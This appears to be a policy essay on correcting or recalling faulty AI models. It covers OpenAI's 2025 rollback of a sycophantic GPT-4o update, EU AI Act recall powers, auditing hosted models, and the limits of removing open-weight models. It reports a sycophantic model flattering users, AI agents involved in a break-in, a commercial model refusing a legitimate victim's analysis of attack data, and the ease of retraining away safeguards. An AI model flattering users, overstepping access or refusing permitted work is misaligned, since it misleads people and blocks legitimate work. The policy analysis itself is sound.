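OpenAI took about three days to recognise the fault and two to correct it, whereas Samsung's unusually successful phone recall took seven months. Switching back to the old version took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Free users got the old version back first and paying users later on the Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

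Most of the public warning came from outside OpenAI. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports from users and concern among AI experts and former executives. But OpenAI had a chance to stop the update before release. None of the tests it used to decide whether a model was ready measured sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, since people tend to enjoy flattery. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results, despite its testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

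The two-step correction shows how the milder responses can be useful. The new system prompt reduced much of the harm within hours, and OpenAI restored the old version without waiting to see whether the prompt would be enough.

OpenAI disclosed a good deal, though only afterwards. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it conceded that its release notes contained too little information. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage. In the second statement, OpenAI explained how it trains and tests its updates. Its provisional explanation for the fault was that several changes which had each looked beneficial, including a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the training that kept flattery in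 check. OpenAI didn't report there how many people used the faulty version, whether it harmed anyone, or how the old and new versions score on a test for sycophancy. Outsiders could see that ChatGPT flattered them less, but they had no figures from OpenAI for measuring the improvement.

### Who can order a correction

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply in April 2025, so OpenAI restored the old version on its own initiative. The Act now has two sets of powers for when a provider doesn't want to act, one for AI systems such as the pendant and one for general-purpose models such as Tern 2.

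artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* gives the definitions. A recall of an AI system is any measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use once deployers have it. A withdrawal prevents a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Switching off a hosted system that companies already use is therefore a recall in law, although it takes no more effort than a withdrawal. The definition fits consumer chatbots less well, because people who use AI for private purposes don't count as deployers. Both definitions also cover only systems, and the Act never defines the recall of a model.

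#### AI systems

The provider has the first duty to act. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform the deployers. Lawmakers postponed this duty along with other high-risk rules.

If the provider does too little, a national authority can require it to bring the system into line with the Act, withdraw it or recall it by a set date, according to the copy of the law on Springlex. For a system that presents a risk, Article 79 allows at most 15 working days. *Article 83*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, lists paperwork faults that can also lead to a restriction or recall, including missing technical documents and failure to register in the EU database. The authority first gives the provider time to fix the fault and issues the order only if the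 fault persists.

Many countries were slow to set up the offices that would use these powers. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for market surveillance, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

#### General-purpose models

The Austrian authority could order the pendant company to stop using the February version of Tern 2, but it couldn't order Norrland to retire that version for everyone. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a national authority may only ask the Commission to act.

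Under *Article 93*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission itself may request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request.

The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for a recall, which is far more drastic. If the Commission requested a recall without an evaluation, the provider would probably challenge it as disproportionate, so the Commission is likely to evaluate the model first.

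The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" before the Commission requests anything. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. Norrland might promise to restore the January version and test every later one on slurred speech. A dialogue could be quicker than a contested order, but Article 93 sets no deadline for either.

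#### Whether anyone has used these powers

The Commission has threatened a recall but does not appear to have requested one. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September 2026 that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise this publicly in connection with particular incidents. The Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU, which anyone carrying out a recall would need to know first. Stanciuc reports that in December the Commission told Bloomberg it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic. There also appears to be no published case of a national authority recalling an AI system under the Act.

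By then the Commission had held its powers for four months, while OpenAI had replaced a faulty model in a day. This comparison is a little unfair because the Commission has to establish facts that a provider already knows. A recall might have achieved little, since the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never on the market. An order to limit internal testing would have been more useful, but it is unclear whether Article 93 allows one when a model hasn't been released.

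Data protection law has led to something close to a national suspension. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. O'Brien and colleagues cite this block as a sign that companies already have some of the tools for deployment corrections. The block also shows that a provider can restrict a hosted model in one country without switching it off elsewhere.

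### Problems that a switch doesn't solve

#### Customers who rely on the faulty version

Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took its science model Galactica offline after three days. Neither had been public long enough for many businesses to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to hesitate more once many other products rely on their models, because a shutdown breaks those products and sends customers to competitors. A company that withdraws a faulty model may lose business to one that doesn't fix a similar fault.

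They recommend settling this before anything goes wrong. Contracts should allow the developer to restrict a model in an emergency without penalties for missing its promised hours of service. Customers with safety-critical products should have a backup ready, such as an older model, simpler software or a human operator. The pendant company could route calls to a staffed centre whenever Tern 2 is unavailable. It would pay for this every month, and the expense would look wasteful until Norrland suspended the model.

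#### Fixes that fail or cause new faults

Returning to an earlier version is usually safer than releasing a new fix, because people have already used that version and know many of its faults. But this works only if the update introduced the fault. O'Brien and colleagues say the developer may have to remove earlier versions too if nobody knows whether they share the fault.

A newly trained version is riskier. Norrland could train Tern 2 on recordings of stroke patients and find that it now sends ambulances to people who are just tired. OpenAI suspects that several changes that seemed good did the damage together, which is a reason to retest the whole model and not just the part that changed. Training can also hide a fault without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers but doesn't directly remove its ability to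 produce them.

Other fixes fail because the company stops the behaviour without finding out what allowed it, as OpenAI did with its agents before the Hugging Face break-in.

#### Harm that has already happened

Restoring an old version doesn't take back the answers people have already received. If a chatbot encouraged someone to stop taking a medicine, changing the model won't make them start again. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a model has helped somebody design a dangerous pathogen and the design is circulating, blocking the user's account no longer contains it.

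Providers of hosted models do have an advantage over the makers of toys and heaters, because they often keep records of who used the faulty version and what it told them. Suppose pendant wearers made 900 calls between 9 February and the switch, and the system dismissed 60 of them. Staff could listen to all 60 in a day and phone anyone whose speech was slurred. For a chatbot with millions of users, software could search the conversations for the dangerous kind of answer, and the provider could write to the people who got one. The search would examine private conversations, so it should cover only that fault. Unlike the product rules on recalls, Article 93 doesn't mention a duty to notify affected people directly, so the Commission should include one in any measure it requests.

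### Confirming the fix and closing the case

When a company repairs a heater, the owner or an inspector can open it to check the repair, but users of a hosted model see only its answers. If Norrland announced that it had restored the January version, the pendant company could play its 400 recordings again and check that the number of dismissed calls had fallen to around 8, but it couldn't tell whether Norrland had restored the old weights or just added a filter that recognises those recordings.

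*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models while they are in use. Fifteen use technology that commercial providers already run. But Ansari finds that these are ready to use only if the company serving the model cooperates, and that one way it could cheat is by lying about which model is running. A hash has the same weakness, since it proves that a company has a certain file but not that the file produced a particular answer.

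In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent auditors access to confidential records, staff and the inside of the model. They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best of today's practice, and at the second, auditors rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible, so for now outsiders can make cheating difficult but can't rule it out.

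Testers can do a fair amount without special access. They should use ordinary customer accounts, so that the provider can't easily give them a different model, and recordings the provider has never heard. They also need enough recordings. If a new version of Tern 2 makes no mistakes in 400 calls, testers can be 95% confident only that it dismisses fewer than about 1 in 130. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 calls without a mistake. The January version doesn't meet that standard either, because it dismissed 1 call in 50. Restoring it reduces the danger while Norrland works on a better version, but the case should stay open.

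There is no agreed rule for when to close one. Sidhu and colleagues list the question of when an AI incident begins and ends as an open problem. Much depends on what counts as resolved, because the code of practice's deadline for a provider's final report runs from that point. For a serious fault, an authority could ask for the following evidence:

- The provider has kept a copy of the faulty version, can reproduce the fault on it, and can make the fault disappear by changing the suspected cause.
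- Testers from outside the company have measured how often the fault occurs before and after the correction, and have published both figures.
- The corrected version does no worse in the other uses that customers depend on.
- The provider's records show that no customer, reseller or partner still receives the faulty version.
- The provider or deployer has contacted the people whom the fault may have harmed.

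The copy matters because a quick correction can destroy the evidence. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes preserving evidence the first step, so that it happens before a preferred explanation becomes the official one. Preserving evidence need not delay the correction of a hosted model, since the provider can store the faulty weights, the system prompt and the logs and switch versions the same night.

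OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025 would have met only part of this standard. It gave a provisional cause and confirmed that the earlier version of GPT-4o was in use, but included no failure rates or outside tests. Those omissions may be acceptable for a chatbot that is too agreeable in most conversations, but not for a model that decides who gets an ambulance. The replies about hunger suggest that the stakes with the flattering version were sometimes closer to those of the ambulance model.

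Even good evidence goes out of date, because the provider can change the model again the next day. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. An authority could apply this to the Tern 2 case by closing it on the condition that any new version of the model pass the slurred-speech test before it answers an emergency call.

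## Responding when a model's weights are already public

Norrland AI can move all its hosted customers back to the January version of Tern 2 in one night, but it can't do this for people who downloaded the February weights. Suppose a software company in Porto that Norrland has never heard of compressed those weights, called the result Gaivota and built it into an emergency line for fishing crews. Gaivota will keep mistaking slurred speech for drunkenness until the company learns of the fault and replaces the model.

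### Why nobody can recall the copies

Anyone who has a model's files can copy them for almost nothing and run them on a computer with no internet connection. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can't monitor or limit the use of a downloaded copy, cut off an abuser, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. Other people can also remove the safeguards and publish the result, and the developer may never know. As *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out, OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o but not gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

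Often nobody has a list of who holds the weights. A hosting site can count downloads, but many of them come from software that repeatedly fetches the same files, and the count leaves out copies that people share with each other.

A model with public weights is most like a heater from an online seller who has disappeared. Nobody can make the seller write to the buyers, so authorities can only take down the listing, look out for more parcels and warn the public. But the seller shipped a fixed number of heaters, which eventually break or get thrown away, whereas copies of a model don't wear out and can be copied again. If owners return 99 of 100 dangerous heaters, 99% of the fire risk is gone. Deleting 99 of 100 copies of a model that helps to build weapons reduces the risk much less, because the person who keeps the last copy is probably the one who wanted it for building weapons, and can upload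 it again.

Models fall out of use as better ones appear, but this can take years. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face in August 2024.

How much a response can achieve therefore depends on why people have the model. The Porto company doesn't want its emergency line to ignore people having strokes, so it will replace Gaivota once it knows about the fault. Someone who chose a model because it helps with crime will ignore a warning like that, or may take it as a recommendation.

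### What happened after removals

Runway, the company that had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed the model's original Hugging Face page at the end of August 2024. A Stanford study, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, had found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the model. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. In IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), safety researchers wrote that they thought their questions to Hugging Face had prompted the removal. Both accounts could be partly true.

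IEEE Spectrum reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was downloaded more than 6 million times in the month before Runway removed it from Hugging Face. The model and hundreds of its derivatives stayed available on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. The model also returned to Hugging Face, where the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes its page as a mirror with no connection to Runway. *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* links to a file with the same hash as Runway's original. The removal mainly inconvenienced people whose software downloaded the model from the old address, and they only had to enter a new one.

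Civitai carried out a far larger removal in 2025. It banned models of real people that May, under pressure from payment processors, and deleted at least 50,000. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) had collected data on more than 221,000 of Civitai's adapters, small add-on files that change what an image generator produces. More than 33,000 of them, about 15%, imitated particular real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 1.5 million downloads from Civitai of model variants that imitate real people, for just two families of image generators.

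Civitai had announced the ban shortly before the deletions, which gave users time to copy models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that they had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". They also built a separate website where anyone could enter a deleted model's name or hash and find the new copy. The same hashes that help a company find faulty models can therefore help people find banned ones. Still, the 5,000 are only about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. Some of the rest may be on other sites or private computers, but casual users can no longer find them by typing a celebrity's name into Civitai.

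In October 2026 Hugging Face took down a derivative of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the same uploader still offered a similar derivative and that Hugging Face didn't explain the difference. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Its rules ban models designed for breaking into systems, but a model that never refuses requests may not have been designed for any particular purpose. There are no published download figures for the deleted derivative.

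Hugging Face has also removed files that attack the people who download them. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), an imitation of an OpenAI tool showed more than 200,000 downloads before its removal in May 2026, though that number was probably inflated. In November a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site and found malicious contents in five. Those five had 2,428 downloads, and one copy was still live on another site, Ollama, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026). These cases are closer to ordinary product recalls, because anyone who has the file could be harmed by it and so has a reason to delete it.

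Nobody appears to have measured how much a model's use falls after its removal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that removal can't undo existing copies but is a significant barrier for many casual misusers. The Civitai case fits this conclusion and also suggests that a site should delete a model before announcing its removal. Even without an announcement, some copies would probably survive, since members of *LibreAGI* (2026), a private file-sharing site, already store open models so that the models outlast the sites hosting them.

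### What can still be done after release

| Response | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from hosting sites | People who look for the model in the usual places | Anyone who already has a copy or knows another source |
| Notice to registered downloaders | Companies and researchers who gave a working address | People who gave a false name or got the files elsewhere |
| Warning on derivative models | Users of public derivatives with a known parent | Users of private or unlabelled derivatives |
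| Corrected release | Holders who hear of the fault and want to fix it | Holders who never update, and misusers who prefer the old version |
| Action by cloud companies | People who rent computers to run large models | People with their own machines or a less careful supplier |
| Licence terms | Companies that fear a lawsuit | Criminals and anonymous users |
| Protection of likely targets | Possible victims, whoever has the model | Targets who can't defend themselves or don't know they need to |

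Removal would work better if sites also stopped deleted files from coming back. The journalist at 404 Media found the re-uploaded models by looking up hashes that Wagner and Cetinic had recorded. Hugging Face could check every new upload against a list of such hashes, much as the Commission's web crawler looks for notified products. An uploader can defeat this check by changing the file slightly, but many people who re-upload models in bulk won't bother.

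To send notices, a developer has to know who downloaded the model. Hugging Face lets uploaders require people to log in and accept conditions first, which gives the uploader a list of accounts. If Norrland had done this with Tern 2, it could have written to the Porto company directly. Direct contact was the one thing that clearly raised responses in product recalls, though there seem to be no figures on how many people act on a notice about a faulty model. But such a list also records who uses which model, and some researchers and dissidents have good reasons for staying off it.

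#### Finding derivative models

Many model pages on Hugging Face already name the base model, so the site could show a warning about Tern 2 on the page of every derivative that names it as the base. But the Porto company may not have named a base model. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to trace a derivative whose maker didn't record its origin. Researchers have reconstructed family trees by comparing the weights of different models, and statistical tests can show whether two models were trained independently. A developer can also hide a watermark in the weights, a pattern that identifies the model even after some changes, but making a watermark harder to remove also makes it harder to hide. Users can switch off a watermark that is added while the model is producing text.

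These methods need access to the weights or at least to the model's answers. They could connect Gaivota to Tern 2 if the Porto company had published Gaivota, but not if it kept the model on its own server. The number of models is also a problem. The malware scan in November shows that one researcher can check millions of repositories for suspicious files, but finding out which models dismiss callers with slurred speech would mean running each one. Casper and colleagues treat testing even thousands of models as an unsolved problem.

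#### Corrections, clouds and licences

A corrected release is the best response to an accidental fault, but it reaches users more slowly than an update to a hosted model. The Porto company has to learn about it, compress the new weights, test the emergency line again and install the result. Every other maker of a derivative must do the same. The old version should stay available to researchers studying the fault, but hosting sites should stop offering it as the default.

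Cloud companies matter most for the largest models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 1,500 gigabytes, while a top graphics card for home use holds about 32 gigabytes. Most users will therefore rent computers or pay someone else to run it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes distribution platforms and deployers as the main remaining points of control, where identity checks and monitoring are still possible. A cloud company that offers the model as a service can stop offering it within an afternoon. One that only rents out machines generally doesn't look at its customers' files, and hospitals and banks would object if it started to. This kind of control doesn't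 work for image generators, because many of them run on a home computer.

A licence can forbid certain uses, and it could require users to stop running a version the developer has withdrawn. The page for *GLM-5.3* lists a licence written for that model, so developers set their own terms. The Porto company would probably comply, since it has customers and a reputation to protect. A licence would be almost useless against somebody planning a cyberattack, because that person is already risking prison.

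#### Protecting the targets

Only the last response in the table works without finding the misuser or a copy of the model. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Browser makers can fix such flaws and push users to update. Users who do are protected from attacks on those flaws, whether they come from a copy of GLM-5.3 or a human hacker. The developer of a dangerous open-weight model should therefore send its test results to the likely targets early, ideally before publishing the weights.

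This approach fails where the target has no defence to install. Someone whose face appears in a sexual deepfake can ask sites to delete the image, but can't stop a stranger from making another. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when simply asked to. Only 3% of the image tools had any moderation. Hugging Face can add moderation to tools that run on its own site, but not to copies that people have downloaded.

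### What developers can do before release

None of these responses reliably stops a determined misuser, so developers have to do most of the work of preventing misuse before the weights are public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) similarly argues that everything a developer does before a release matters more because the release is irreversible.

#### Testing the modified model

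Unlike a hosted model, an open-weight model needs safety testing in the modified forms other people will give it, as well as in the form its developer releases. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it towards harmful uses to see how dangerous it could become. Casper and colleagues knew of no other developer of a leading open-weight model that had reported such a test before release.

On questions about the practical knowledge needed for biological weapons, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. One more open model adds little danger if similar ones are already public, as these results suggest. But if every developer reasons this way, they will use each release to justify the next, and nobody will decide whether the overall level of risk is acceptable.

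A model's training to refuse harmful requests doesn't withstand much modification. Casper and colleagues report that the strongest defence confirmed by outside testers lasted several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Even a defence that lasted thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat.

#### Staged access

A developer can offer a model first to selected testers, then as a hosted service, and only later publish the weights. If testers find a serious problem in either of the first two stages, the developer can still withdraw the model. Moonshot did a short version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was available as a hosted service from late October 2026 and as weights from 4 November. Customers could test the hosted model before the weights were published, although Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, complained that nobody outside the company could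 check its figures during that time. Customers could not test what happened to the model after retraining. Less than two weeks is also very little time for outside testing, and a developer should give trusted testers the weights themselves during the hosted stage.

#### Filtering the training data

The most promising safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to recover. An *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) update says recent evidence favours filtering as a more robust defence, but calls techniques for open-weight models immature overall. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. One method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but discarded many harmless documents. Filtering does less to change general tendencies, such as whether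 a model refuses harmful requests. A model with no knowledge of a pathogen may also still answer questions about it well if anyone gives it the relevant textbook.

Hacking is a harder case than biology, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and reported the effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on a hacking test:

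| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro before the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro after the removal | 81% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. It also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker who fails can usually try again. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing numbers that show how limited the effect was.

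One possible reason is that the removal came late. Maier says K3.1 Pro was built on the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mostly in its later training. Models acquire most of their knowledge in the first and longest phase of training, so the base may already have contained much of Kimi's hacking knowledge. By 11 November, a week after Moonshot published the weights, Stokel-Walker had found an "unrestricted" derivative on Hugging Face. Filtering has an advantage over refusals because the makers of a derivative can't simply restore the missing training, but they still start with a model that is already good at hacking.

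### Openness and restriction

Open weights let outsiders check a correction, which they can't fully do with a hosted model. Any laboratory can run the downloadable January and February weights on the same 400 recordings, repeat the test years later and look inside the model for the cause. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best available.

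Independent repair is just as valuable. The Porto company could train Gaivota on recordings of slurred speech without waiting for Norrland, then publish the correction. If Norrland went bankrupt, users of its hosted model would lose access to it, but Gaivota would still answer calls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* adds that open weights let people keep their data on their own machines, adapt models to neglected languages and depend less on a few large companies.

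In July 2026, Hugging Face first used leading commercial models over the internet to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) reports that this did not work. The analysis required sending the models large amounts of real attack data. *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the commercial model refused and that the company turned to an open-weight one. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in telling this story, but a safeguard that blocks a victim in the middle of an attack is a real disadvantage of closed models.

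One argument for restriction is that a developer can publish withheld weights later but can't take back published ones. Open release has also already caused harm. Casper and colleagues point out that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and the children had no say in the release. The method that lets the Porto company repair Gaivota also lets others remove its safeguards. Some of the benefits of release don't require a public download, because a developer can give independent researchers the weights under contract.

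Alan Woodward, a security expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he sees giving everyone models with the safeguards already removed as different. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing safeguards, counters that the tool only turns a model into "an answering machine" and doesn't make its users criminals. They are right about different people, since easy access mostly adds casual misusers, along with many harmless users who are tired of refusals.

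The disagreement depends largely on how much time developers gain by restricting access to weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If one developer withholds its weights, another may publish an equally capable model within months. That delay is quite useful if browser makers use it to fix flaws, but it makes very little difference if nobody prepares.

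Two papers propose a middle course between open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would base the degree of openness on demonstrated safety rather than ideology, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would keep only the most capable tier of models closed. A middle course seems right for the clear cases. A model like Tern 2, whose faults harm people by accident, is probably safer with its weights public, because more people can find and repair the faults. A model that gives a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon should stay closed, because repair wouldn't help and the possible harm is enormous. Models with hacking skills fall between these two cases, and the available evidence doesn't show whether releasing them helps attackers or defenders more.

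### What the AI Act requires of open-weight models

The AI Act allows open-weight models and relaxes some duties for their developers. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must normally also prepare technical documents for the AI Office and give information to companies that build on the model. They are exempt from these two additional duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it.

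A model doesn't qualify for the exemption just because people can download it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models exclude, for example, licences that allow only research or non-commercial use. A developer that wants its licence to ban dangerous uses, or to require people to stop running a withdrawn version, may therefore have to give up the exemption.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Even when the weights are public, Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A developer that has published its weights can't watch how people use them, so it will learn of most incidents from victims, customers or the news. It therefore needs a public address for reports and someone to read them.

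Products built on an open-weight model get no general exemption either. If the Porto company's emergency line counts as a high-risk system, it will have to meet the rules for such systems once they apply, just as it would if it were built on a hosted model.

The Act is weakest on modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards requires a tiny fraction of that, so someone who does it and uploads the result will usually have no duties as a model provider. The original developer has no control over the uploaded version.

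Requesting a recall would achieve little here. The Commission could have Norrland take down its download page, publish corrected weights and warn the users it knows of, but Norrland couldn't delete the files in Porto. The Commission has more influence before release, because developers that sign the code of practice must send the AI Office a safety report on a model with systemic risk by the time they put it on the market. For an open-weight model, that report should include tests of modified versions, and the AI Office should read it before the weights are public.
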